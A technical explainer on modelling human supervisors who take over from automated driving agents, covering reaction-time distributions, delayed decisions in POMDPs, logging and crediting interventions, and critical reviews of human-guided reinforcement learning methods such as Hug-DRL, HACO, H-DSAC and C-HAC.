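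These times are measured from a takeover request, which a supervisor may not get. In real-vehicle tests of two cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that when lane-keeping reached its limits, the cars issued the request an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. A supervisor who waited for the request would almost certainly respond too late. The modeller should therefore measure response time from when the hazard becomes visible.

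Disengagement is also a poor starting point. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using driver assistance on real roads. In 65.6% of the reviewed takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the system disengaged.

Average takeover times don't show the slowest responses, which matter most for safety. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than average. If 80% of drivers respond in 1.5 seconds and 20% in 7.6 seconds, the mean is also 2.72 seconds. A model that assigns every driver the mean time predicts that all of them respond within four seconds, but one in five does not.

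#### Adding pending commands to the state

To represent a fixed delay, separate the supervisor's decision from the moment it reaches the pedal. Let $h_t$ be the decision at step $t$. At ten steps per second, an assumed delay of 1.2 seconds means that the car responds at step $t$ to the decision $h_{t-12}$. The state must include the decisions still on their way:

$$\tilde s_t = (s_t,\ h_{t-12},\ h_{t-11},\ \dots,\ h_{t-1})$$

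At each step, the oldest decision in the queue takes effect and is removed, and a new one drawn from $\pi_H(\cdot \mid s_t)$ is added. With two possible actions, "watch" and "brake", a queue of 12 decisions has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible combinations. A model with 10,000 traffic states would therefore grow to about 41 million states.

Most of those combinations describe a supervisor who repeatedly changes their mind. If a supervisor who decides to brake keeps braking until the hazard is over, the queue depends only on when they decided. It then has 13 possible values, from zero steps of braking (no decision to brake) to twelve. Recording the number of braking steps instead of the full queue makes the model 315 times smaller.

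When the delay is in a person, there is also a problem of observability. The agent can record the commands it sends to a slow actuator, but it cannot observe a decision the supervisor has made and not yet carried out. If the solver treats the queue of pending decisions as observable, the resulting policy will depend on information the agent won't have. The queue should therefore be a hidden variable in a POMDP.

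A simpler alternative is to record the number of steps $k$ since the hazard became visible, and to let the probability of starting to brake depend on it:

$$r_k = \Pr(\text{braking starts at step } k \mid \text{it has not started before})$$

These probabilities can reproduce any distribution of reaction times, including a skewed one. The agent can keep the count itself if it has detected the hazard.

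Estimating $r_k$ requires care when hazards end before the supervisor responds. Suppose that in 80 of 100 hazards the supervisor has not braked after one second, and that the agent has already braked in 30 of those 80. If the supervisor starts braking in the next step in five of the remaining 50, the estimate is $5/50 = 0.10$. Dividing by all 80 would give 0.06, which would make supervisors seem slower to respond than they are.

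### Control after a takeover

The danger can continue after a driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis* includes 2,031 events in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these events, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

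These figures show that a model should not move the car straight to a safe state when the supervisor takes over. The drivers may not have made things worse, since the gap was already closing and might have closed further under automation.

The decision in the hazard example is sensitive to this. It assumes that a crash follows the supervisor's braking with probability 0.005. If that probability is $c$ and the supervisor brakes with probability 0.95, keeping speed has an expected loss of

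$$0.95 \times 100c + 0.05 \times 20 = 95c + 1$$

This is below the 2.5 for braking only if $c$ is less than 0.016. The agent therefore should not rely on an attentive supervisor whose late or gentle braking leaves a 2% chance of a crash.

Lin and colleagues use a simple model of imperfect control. The human takes the best action with probability $q + (1-q)/n$ and each of the others with probability $(1-q)/n$, where $n$ is the number of actions. With $q = 0.9$ and three actions, the best one has probability 0.933 and the others 0.033 each. The model's weakness for driving is that all mistakes are equally likely, so pressing the accelerator instead of the brake is as probable as braking too gently.

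#### A model with perceptual and motor limits

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* derives a driver's mistakes from limits on what the driver can perceive and do. Its model is a POMDP from the driver's point of view, in which the surrounding traffic is only partly observable. The simulated driver learns to drive well by reinforcement learning, subject to three limits.

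Distance estimates contain random errors, which grow with the true distance $r$ up to a maximum:

$$\sigma(r) = \min\Big(\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + (k_\sigma r)^2},\ \sigma_{\max}\Big)$$

If the error is 1 metre at close range and reaches its maximum of 5 metres at 150 metres, the typical error at 75 metres is 2.6 metres. The driver also dislikes looming, the rapid growth of an approaching object in the field of view, so the reward includes a penalty of $c\tanh(v/r)$, where $v$ is the closing speed and $c$ now measures how strong the dislike is. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the penalty is $0.46c$ at 20 metres and $0.10c$ at 100 metres.

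Finally, the driver's actions reach the car after a delay of up to 20 steps. The longest delay is 2 seconds if these are the driver's decision steps and 0.4 seconds if they are simulator updates. The paper doesn't make clear which kind of step it means, so anyone who reuses the model should check.

The limits vary between drivers and from moment to moment, so the method estimates them during the takeover with a particle filter. It keeps 20 guesses at the two error parameters, the dislike of looming and the delay. For each guess, it simulates the last half-second of driving and compares the result with what the car did. It gives more weight to guesses that fit well, and shifts all of them slightly at random so the estimate can follow a change. It then uses the weighted average to predict the next three seconds.

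To test it, the researchers recorded 1,312 takeovers by 41 people aged 20 to 35 in a full-scale driving simulator. The car approached roadworks at 100 km/h and issued a takeover request four to ten seconds before reaching them, while the driver was watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading. They then evaluated the predictions on 200 of the takeovers that ended in a collision.

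| Method | Warned at least 0.5 s ahead | At least 1 s ahead | At least 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive model | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Learned driver without the limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| All cars keep their speed and heading | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

The adaptive model's advantage is large, but the comparison uses only takeovers that ended in a collision. It therefore doesn't measure false alarms, and a method that always warned would score 100% in every column. The 200 cases were about 57% of all collisions, so about 350 takeovers, or 27%, ended in a collision. The task was therefore much harder than most takeovers on the road.

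The researchers also checked whether unusually high values of the estimated limits coincided with unusual eye movements. For the two error parameters, the average match rate was above 0.75, but about half of the periods of unusual eye movement did not match any unusually high estimates. Any overlap counted as a match, and about 35% of the recording counted as unusual on one measure of gaze alone. Many matches would therefore occur by chance, so the result is only weak evidence that the parameters describe what was happening in the driver's mind.

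In the two-action model, this method can provide $\pi_H$ for the seconds after a takeover, but not the probability that a supervisor takes over unprompted, because every trial began with a request.

### Takeovers for other reasons

Supervisors often take over because they want to go somewhere else. Of the 16,446 takeovers in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis*, the researchers kept 6,206 in which the driver continued in the lane or behind another vehicle. The 62% they removed included turns, lane changes, stops at traffic lights and unclear cases. An agent that treated every takeover as criticism would learn to avoid the approaches to junctions where drivers turn off.

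If the supervisor's destination is known, adding it to the state solves much of the problem. Otherwise, the destination can be another hidden variable in a POMDP. A supervisor who signals before taking over gives the agent strong evidence of a planned manoeuvre.

To study takeovers that do express disagreement, the researchers compared the assisted car with a model of human braking. They fitted the model to 822 cases in which drivers took over and kept following the same vehicle for at least five seconds. They then tested it on other drivers, giving it the lead vehicle's actual motion, and its typical error in the gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres. Next, they simulated one second of human driving from the same starting point as the assisted car. When the assisted car let the vehicle ahead loom larger than the simulated human did, disengagement was more likely to follow.

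The difference between the two is a promising state variable because it measures how far the agent departs from what the supervisor might have done. However, the evidence shows only an association. Heavy traffic, for example, could cause both the looming and the takeover.

### Three tests on logged drives

#### Does the agent's action predict the supervisor's?

If the agent and supervisor choose simultaneously and the state is complete, the agent's action should not improve a prediction of the supervisor's. To test this, fit one model $\hat\pi_0$ that predicts $a_H$ from the state and another, $\hat\pi_1$, that also uses $a_A$. Then compare them on $N$ steps from drives that neither has seen:

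$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log\hat\pi_1(a_H^i \mid s^i, a_A^i) - \log\hat\pi_0(a_H^i \mid s^i)\Big]$$

A value clearly above zero means the agent's action helps predict the supervisor's action. In the earlier example with one-second steps, the supervisor braked with probability 0.05 if the agent braked and 0.40 if it held speed, and perfectly fitted models would give $\Delta = 0.098$. The margin of error should come from the variation between drivers, because thousands of steps from one driver are not independent.

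A positive result means that one party is responding to the other within the step or that the state omits something. Adding small random changes to the agent's commands in a simulator can help distinguish these explanations. If the supervisor's actions still depend on the agent's, the supervisor is responding to them, and the model needs $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, a_A)$ or shorter steps.

The test works only if the agent's actions vary within a state. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, $a_A$ adds no information to $s$, so the result will be near zero even if the supervisor would respond to a different action.

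#### Does history improve the prediction?

The same comparison works with history in place of $a_A$, such as the supervisor's response to the last hazard or the time since they last looked at the road. The state should already include the current pedal positions and who has control. Otherwise, history will always help, because someone who is braking now will usually still be braking a tenth of a second later. Testing only the steps at which an intervention could start also avoids this problem.

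With the attention probabilities used above, a supervisor misses 24% of hazards that follow a miss and 12% of those that follow a braking response. A builder would need to log about 430 hazards for this difference to reach two standard errors. With a smaller log, the builder can easily fail to detect memory that matters to the agent's decision.

If history helps, the builder should look for the variable that explains why. For example, a recent glance at a screen may explain the pattern better than a list of past actions, and it adds less to the state.

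#### Does the fit hold for later hours and new drivers?

The builder should fit the model to early hours and test it on later ones, then fit it to some drivers and test it on others. Splitting the steps of a log at random would put nearly identical moments from the same drive in both the fitting and the test data. If a model predicts 40 takeovers in the later hours and the supervisors make 22, the difference is 2.8 standard deviations if takeovers are independent, but it is less conclusive if they come in clusters.

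In a driver-assistance experiment, Lam trained on three simulated courses and tested on a fourth, which shows whether a model works on a new road. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis* tests on drivers who were not in the training set. Feng recommends also holding out interaction policies, the rules by which the car decides when and how to address the driver. The log should record when the car chose not to prompt the driver. Otherwise, prompts may seem to help only because the car issued them in easier situations.

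Results for new drivers should include each driver's error as well as the average. If nine drivers in ten brake with probability 0.95 and the tenth with 0.6, the average is 0.915. A model that predicts 0.915 for everyone matches the total number of braking responses and has the agent keep its speed. With the tenth driver, the agent loses 8.3 per hazard instead of 2.5.

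## Learning from drives in which the supervisor intervened

Logged drives can train the agent as well as test a model of the supervisor. For either purpose, each step of the log should contain six items:

$$(s,\ a_A,\ a_H,\ I_H,\ u,\ s')$$

Each step is recorded as the state, the agent's action, the supervisor's action, a flag that equals 1 during a takeover, the executed command and the next state. In the hazard example, a rescue is recorded as (Hazard, keep speed, brake, 1, brake, Clear). If the learner uses a reward, the record must include that too.

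The agent's software must keep computing proposals while the human drives, or $a_A$ will be missing at the steps where the two disagreed. The flag distinguishes a takeover from a supervisor action that leaves the agent in control, such as sounding the horn. If control switches fully from one to the other, $u$ can be worked out from the other items, but if an override can fail or the car blends the two commands, the log has to record $u$ as well.

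Published methods often store less. Hug-DRL, the method used in the steering-wheel experiments described earlier, has a memory that Wu and colleagues define as keeping the executed command and the takeover flag but not the agent's overridden proposal. The learner can compute what its current policy would do in a stored state, but not what an earlier policy proposed at the time. It is therefore impossible to tell from the log how far the agent and supervisor disagreed, or whether the supervisor was reacting to the proposal. PVP4Real, the method in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025), comes closer to storing the full list. It sets the human's action to $\varnothing$ when there is no intervention.

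### Crediting the agent with the human's outcome

Suppose the log holds 1,000 hazards in which the agent kept speed and the supervisor braked with probability 0.95. On average it would contain these outcomes:

| Executed command | Hazards | Crashes | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| brake, by the supervisor | 950 | 4.75 | 0.5% |
| keep speed | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| both together | 1,000 | 14.75 | 1.5% |

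A learner that attributes outcomes to the action the agent proposed estimates that keeping speed leads to a crash 1.5% of the time. Without a supervisor, the rate is 20%. Under the original reward, an agent that plans with the lower estimate keeps its speed, which loses 20 in reward per hazard if the car later drives alone.

The 1.5% figure used by the single-agent reduction is correct for this agent with this supervisor, but it should not be applied to a car with no supervisor or a different one. To learn how the car should drive alone, the learner must credit each outcome to $u$, so every rescue counts as evidence about braking.

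Li and colleagues' pseudocode for C-HAC credits the wrong action when the human takes over. It stores the agent's action and the next state at every step before checking whether the human intervened, so the agent's rejected action enters its memory with a next state that the human produced. The accompanying text describes the storage correctly, so the error may be only in the pseudocode, but anyone implementing C-HAC should check for a takeover before storing anything.

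Crediting $u$ leaves little evidence about the actions that the supervisor usually prevents. The estimate of 20% comes from 50 hazards and has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. If the supervisor never missed a hazard, the log would contain no such cases, and a neural network would have to extrapolate from other states. The 50 hazards may also be unrepresentative. If the supervisor tends to ignore hazards that look harmless, the log understates the danger of keeping speed. A simulator can supply the missing cases by restarting from the logged takeover states and letting the agent continue alone.

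A learner can also credit the wrong action across steps. Suppose the agent keeps its speed in one step and the supervisor brakes in the next. A learner that adds up the rewards of both steps credits the agent's first action with the benefit of the supervisor's braking. A one-step target avoids this by adding the first step's reward to the estimated value of continuing with the agent's own policy.

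### How Hug-DRL learns from a takeover

Hug-DRL uses such a target. It modifies TD3, a standard learning algorithm. In TD3, a policy network $\mu(s)$ outputs one command for each state, and two value networks, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, estimate the return that follows a command. In Hug-DRL, the command is a steering angle.

A participant takes control by turning the steering wheel more than five degrees. Control returns to the agent once the wheel has stayed still for 0.2 seconds, so a participant who holds the wheel steady through a bend may give up control without meaning to.

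The value networks learn from the executed command:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j=1,2} \bar Q_j\big(s', \bar\mu(s')\big), \qquad L_Q = \big(y - Q_j(s,u)\big)^2$$

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which make training more stable. Taking the smaller of the two estimates counteracts a tendency to overestimate values. During a takeover $u = a_H$, so this update uses the result to adjust the value of the human's steering rather than that of the agent's proposal.

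Standard TD3 then adjusts $\mu$ in whatever direction raises $Q_1(s,\mu(s))$. This can fail to use what the value network has learned from the human. Suppose the agent steers slightly too little to the left of an obstacle and the human steers right. The network learns that steering right has a high value, but near the agent's own command the value may still rise towards the left, so the policy moves further left. Wu and colleagues add a term that pulls the policy towards the human's command:

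$$L_\mu = -Q_1\big(s,\mu(s)\big) + I_H\,\omega\,\big(a_H-\mu(s)\big)^2$$

The paper's printed loss has the stored command in the first term, so that term would not depend on the policy. The gradient that follows matches the version above, which is the one to implement.

The weight $\omega$ depends on how much better the human's command looks than the agent's:

$$\omega = \lambda^k\Big(\max\big\{\exp\big[Q_1(s,a_H)-Q_1(s,\mu(s))\big],\,1\big\}-1\Big)$$

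Here $k$ is the training episode number and $\lambda$ is slightly below 1. If the human's command has an estimated value 1 higher than the agent's, the expression in the large brackets is 1.72. If its value is lower than the agent's, the weight is zero and the command has no effect on the policy. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the factor $\lambda^k$ falls to 0.37 after 100 episodes and 0.007 after 500, so human guidance gradually stops affecting the policy.

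The 2021 version of the formula also takes the largest exponential over all stored steps, which would give every human command the same weight. Filtering out poor commands, as the text describes, requires a separate weight for each step.

This filter relies on $Q_1$, which is least accurate early in training, when $\lambda^k$ is largest. A good human command may therefore get no weight because $Q_1$ underestimates its value. The exponential also makes the weight sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Doubling all values would turn a difference of 2 into 4 and raise the expression in brackets from 6.4 to 54.

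### The study with 40 participants

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) report the full simulator study in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*. The 40 participants were aged 21 to 34. Ten of them, all with driving licences and 30 minutes of practice, took part in the main comparison of methods. The agent had to change lanes and overtake, and a collision ended the episode. Each participant guided three agents without knowing which method each agent used. Training lasted 500 episodes, and participants could intervene in 30 of every 100.

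The comparison included two simpler ways of learning from takeovers. HI-RL changes the value update but not the policy update. IA-RL also pulls the policy towards the human's command, using a fixed weight. The researchers also ran TD3 ten times without human guidance.

| Method | Average training reward (standard deviation) | Average episode length in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | −0.649 (0.036) | 93.1 |
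| HI-RL | −0.813 (0.434) | 75.8 |
| IA-RL | −0.954 (0.456) | 83.2 |
| TD3, no human | −1.139 (0.567) | 44.3 |

Hug-DRL did best on both measures and matched IA-RL's final reward after only 171 episodes. Its lead over HI-RL in average reward is less certain. The gap is 1.2 standard errors if the groups are treated as independent, although a paired analysis could be more precise because the same people guided both methods. The paper's discussion ranks IA-RL above HI-RL, which matches the episode lengths but not the rewards.

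The averages cover all of training, including the steps in which a participant was steering. The comparison with TD3 therefore partly measures how well people steer compared with an untrained agent.

A second experiment, with 15 other participants, separates the two. Wu and colleagues took agents that could already drive, let people correct them for ten episodes, and then let the agents drive alone for 20. While people could intervene, the average rewards were almost the same: 1.02 for Hug-DRL, 1.06 for IA-RL and 1.03 for HI-RL. These rewards gave almost no indication that HI-RL would do so much worse than the others once the agents drove alone, when the averages fell to 0.92, 0.76 and 0.19 respectively.

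The agents also drove alone in five new traffic scenes. Hug-DRL completed every test drive, compared with 84.6% for TD3, 76.9% for HI-RL and 65.3% for IA-RL. HI-RL and IA-RL, the simpler human-guided methods, did worse than TD3, which had trained without people, although they had earned higher rewards in training. Wu and colleagues suggest that undesirable human actions had disrupted their learning. The percentages fit 26 test drives per method, in which case Hug-DRL completed four more drives than TD3, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

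#### How much guidance, and from whom

When participants watched every episode, they controlled 25.0% of steps. When they could intervene in only 30 episodes per 100, they controlled 14.9% and reported a lower workload. In episodes without guidance, the average reward was −0.26 with continuous supervision and −0.42 with intermittent supervision ($p = 0.064$). The participants had also practised for another 30 minutes before the continuous sessions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of supervision.

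Wu and colleagues also compared participants who had practised in the simulator with those who had not. The average training reward was −0.21 (standard deviation 0.14) for those who had practised and −0.48 (standard deviation 0.17) for the others. The reported $p$-value was 0.11, and they conclude that the method requires no particular proficiency.

The printed averages suggest that the groups differ, and a non-significant result does not show that they are equal. If each group had ten people and the standard deviations describe variation between people, the gap of 0.27 is 3.9 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.42. That is hard to reconcile with $p = 0.11$. The paper describes the test as within-group, although the groups consisted of different people.

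To support a claim of equality, the researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. A margin of 0.1 would require at least about 20 people per group. The study also found no significant difference between people with and without driving licences, but each group had only five people. With a standard deviation of 0.17, the true gap would have to be about 0.34 for such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

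### What HACO achieved in 2022

HACO, which learns from takeovers without a reward from the simulator, is an older benchmark for this kind of training. Li and colleagues tested it in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own road maps. Training took about 50 minutes, and the human controlled about 8,300 of the 30,000 steps. The 83% success rate given earlier is the average of three runs, each with one human subject.

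The reinforcement learning baseline with the success rate closest to HACO's, 82%, trained for a million steps without a human. It had about 2,770 safety violations during training, compared with about 30 for HACO. Most of this difference comes from HACO's shorter training, which took 33 times fewer steps. HACO had 1.0 violations per 1,000 steps and the baseline had 2.8, so the human's protection accounts for less than a threefold reduction.

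The protection also applied only during training. In the tests without a human, HACO had 0.79 violations per episode and the baseline had 0.73. HACO learned to drive about as safely as the baseline, with far less practice and far fewer collisions during training.

Li and colleagues also trained HACO for 8,000 steps in CARLA, a second simulator, using images as input. HACO's success rate in a new town was 35%, which a standard algorithm matched after 500,000 steps.

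### Methods from 2025

The simplest way to use a takeover is online behaviour cloning, which trains the agent to copy the human's action at each takeover step and adds new corrections as they arrive. HG-DAgger works this way and does not train on the steps the agent drove itself. IWR trains on both kinds of step but gives the takeover steps more weight. Neither method uses the fact that the human rejected the agent's proposed action.

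In H-DSAC, by contrast, Li and colleagues learn from both the human's action and the agent's rejected proposal. They keep PVP's targets of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the proposal, but their value network outputs both an average $Q$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. For a human action, the update pushes $Q$ towards 1 with strength $(1-Q)/\sigma^2$. If $Q$ is 0.5, the strength is 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$ and 2 at $\sigma = 0.5$, so the same error produces a larger correction when the network is more confident. The H-DSAC paper mistakenly prints +1 as the target in the gradient for the rejected proposal, but the C-HAC paper prints the correct target, −1.

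C-HAC adds a second stage, in which the agent practises without a human. Li and colleagues copy the policy learned from the human and train the copy on the simulator's reward. The original remains available as a fallback. At each step, a value network estimates the return from both policies' proposals, with averages $Q_r$ for the self-trained copy and $Q_g$ for the human-guided original. The copy drives only if

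$$\Phi\left(\frac{Q_r-Q_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_g^2}}\right) > 0.85$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard deviations of the two estimates. If $Q_r = 12$, $Q_g = 10$ and both standard deviations are 1.5, the confidence is 0.83 and the original drives. With standard deviations of 1, it is 0.92 and the copy drives. In the two-action model, the human-guided policy has become the supervisor and takes over whenever confidence in the copy is too low.

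The following results from the two papers are for new maps in MetaDrive. DSAC is the underlying algorithm without human guidance.

| Method | Human-controlled steps | Total training steps | Collisions per test episode | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 34,900 | 50,000 | 2.1 | 0.30 |
| IWR | 37,100 | 50,000 | 4.00 | 0.70 |
| PVP | 15,700 | 50,000 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| H-DSAC | 14,800 | 50,000 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
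| C-HAC | 15,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| DSAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

The results for the first stage of C-HAC are identical to those for H-DSAC, including the standard deviations, so the two papers probably report the same experiment and should not count as independent confirmation.

H-DSAC's success rate is within run-to-run variation of PVP's. Its collision rate is clearly lower, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The C-HAC paper reports 0.90 collisions per episode for PVP, with the same average return as before. The behaviour-cloning results vary even more between studies. HG-DAgger's success rate is 0.30 here but was 0.04 in the HACO experiments.

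The clearest evidence for the second stage is the comparison with DSAC, which had the same total number of steps. C-HAC had a higher success rate and 176 collisions during training, compared with about 7,400 for DSAC. When the human left, performance dropped temporarily by 20% with the full method, 50% when the switch compared only the averages, and 70% when the agent continued training on the reward with no fallback.

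Li and colleagues also state a theorem that limits how much worse the combined policy can be than the human-guided one:

$$J_{\text{combined}} \ge J_{\text{guided}} - (1-\beta)\,\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\max}\,\Phi^{-1}(\delta)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\beta$ is a weighted share of steps on which the human-guided policy drives, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the standard deviations. In the experiments $\delta = 0.15$, so $\Phi^{-1}(\delta)$ is about −1.04 and the subtracted term becomes negative, which increases the guaranteed improvement. The theorem would then guarantee more improvement when the estimates could be more uncertain, which cannot be right. The evidence for C-HAC's safety therefore comes from its test results.

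On the Tianjin campus, the H-DSAC vehicle needed frequent takeovers for the first 10,000 steps and fewer after that. The takeover rate rose again at about 50,000 steps, when training began to include pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the training route without a takeover, and it later completed a second route it had not trained on. Li and colleagues describe individual manoeuvres from these test drives but give no success or collision rates.

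PVP4Real combines PVP's value targets with online behaviour cloning. Its policy minimises

$$J_\pi = -\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[I_H \log \pi_A(a_H \mid s)\big]$$

where $a$ is drawn from the agent's policy. The second term makes the human's action more likely at takeover steps, much like the imitation term in Hug-DRL. Its weight is fixed, however, and the method assumes that human actions are optimal, so it would copy a clumsy correction as readily as a good one.

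Peng and colleagues tested PVP4Real in MetaDrive with eight runs of 40,000 steps each. A trained driving policy played the supervisor, using the same kind of takeover rule as in EGPO. PVP4Real completed the task more often than HACO and needed fewer interventions than either HACO or PVP. The supervising policy applied the same rule at every step without fatigue, so the reduction in interventions may differ with human supervisors. The supervising policy also had a crash rate of about 10% when it drove by itself.

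In real-world tests of the method, a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot learned to avoid obstacles and follow a person within 15 minutes, which is at most 4,500 steps at five decisions per second. These results show that the method can cope with real cameras and control delays, but neither robot had to deal with road traffic at driving speeds.

### Testing with and without the supervisor

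An evaluation of a trained agent should report how it drives alone, with a supervisor like the one in training, and with a different supervisor. The table shows how much these results can differ in the hazard example, in expected crashes per 1,000 hazards.

| Agent | Alone | With a supervisor who brakes 95% of the time | With a supervisor who brakes 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| always keeps speed | 200 | 14.75 | 83 |
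| brakes in 95% of hazards | 14.75 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| always brakes | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Alone, the first agent has 40 times as many crashes as the third, compared with about three times as many with the better supervisor.

To measure how the agent drives alone, the builder should stop training, switch off any exploration noise and test the agent on routes it has not seen. No supervisor is needed in a simulator or on a closed track. On public roads the supervisor has to stay, and counting every takeover as a crash would overstate the agent's crash rate. In the log of 1,000 hazards above, the supervisor braked in 950, but only 190 of those would otherwise have ended in a crash. Resuming the drive in a simulator from the moment of each takeover, with the agent in control, gives a better estimate if the simulated traffic behaves realistically.

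The agent should then drive the same routes in the same traffic with a supervisor, and the results should include collisions, takeovers and the share of steps under human control. Totals from training cannot replace this test because the agent was still changing while they were collected. A falling takeover rate could mean that the agent is improving, the traffic is easier or the supervisor is paying less attention.

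The last test needs supervisors who did not train the agent, including some with a distracting task, and should report results for each person. The supervisors also need time to get used to the agent, because they may brake less once they trust it. None of the experiments described above tests a finished agent this way. Hug-DRL's proficiency comparison varied the people who trained the agent, not those who supervised the finished agent. Differences between trainers matter too, so the builder should repeat the training with several people and count each trained agent as one result, however many test drives it completes.

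Because crashes are rare, comparing agents takes many test hazards. With the better supervisor, it takes about 930 hazards per agent for the difference in crash rate between the agent that always keeps speed and the one that brakes in 95% of hazards to reach two standard errors. Even 300 hazards without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, and the agent that always brakes crashes in 0.5% of hazards.
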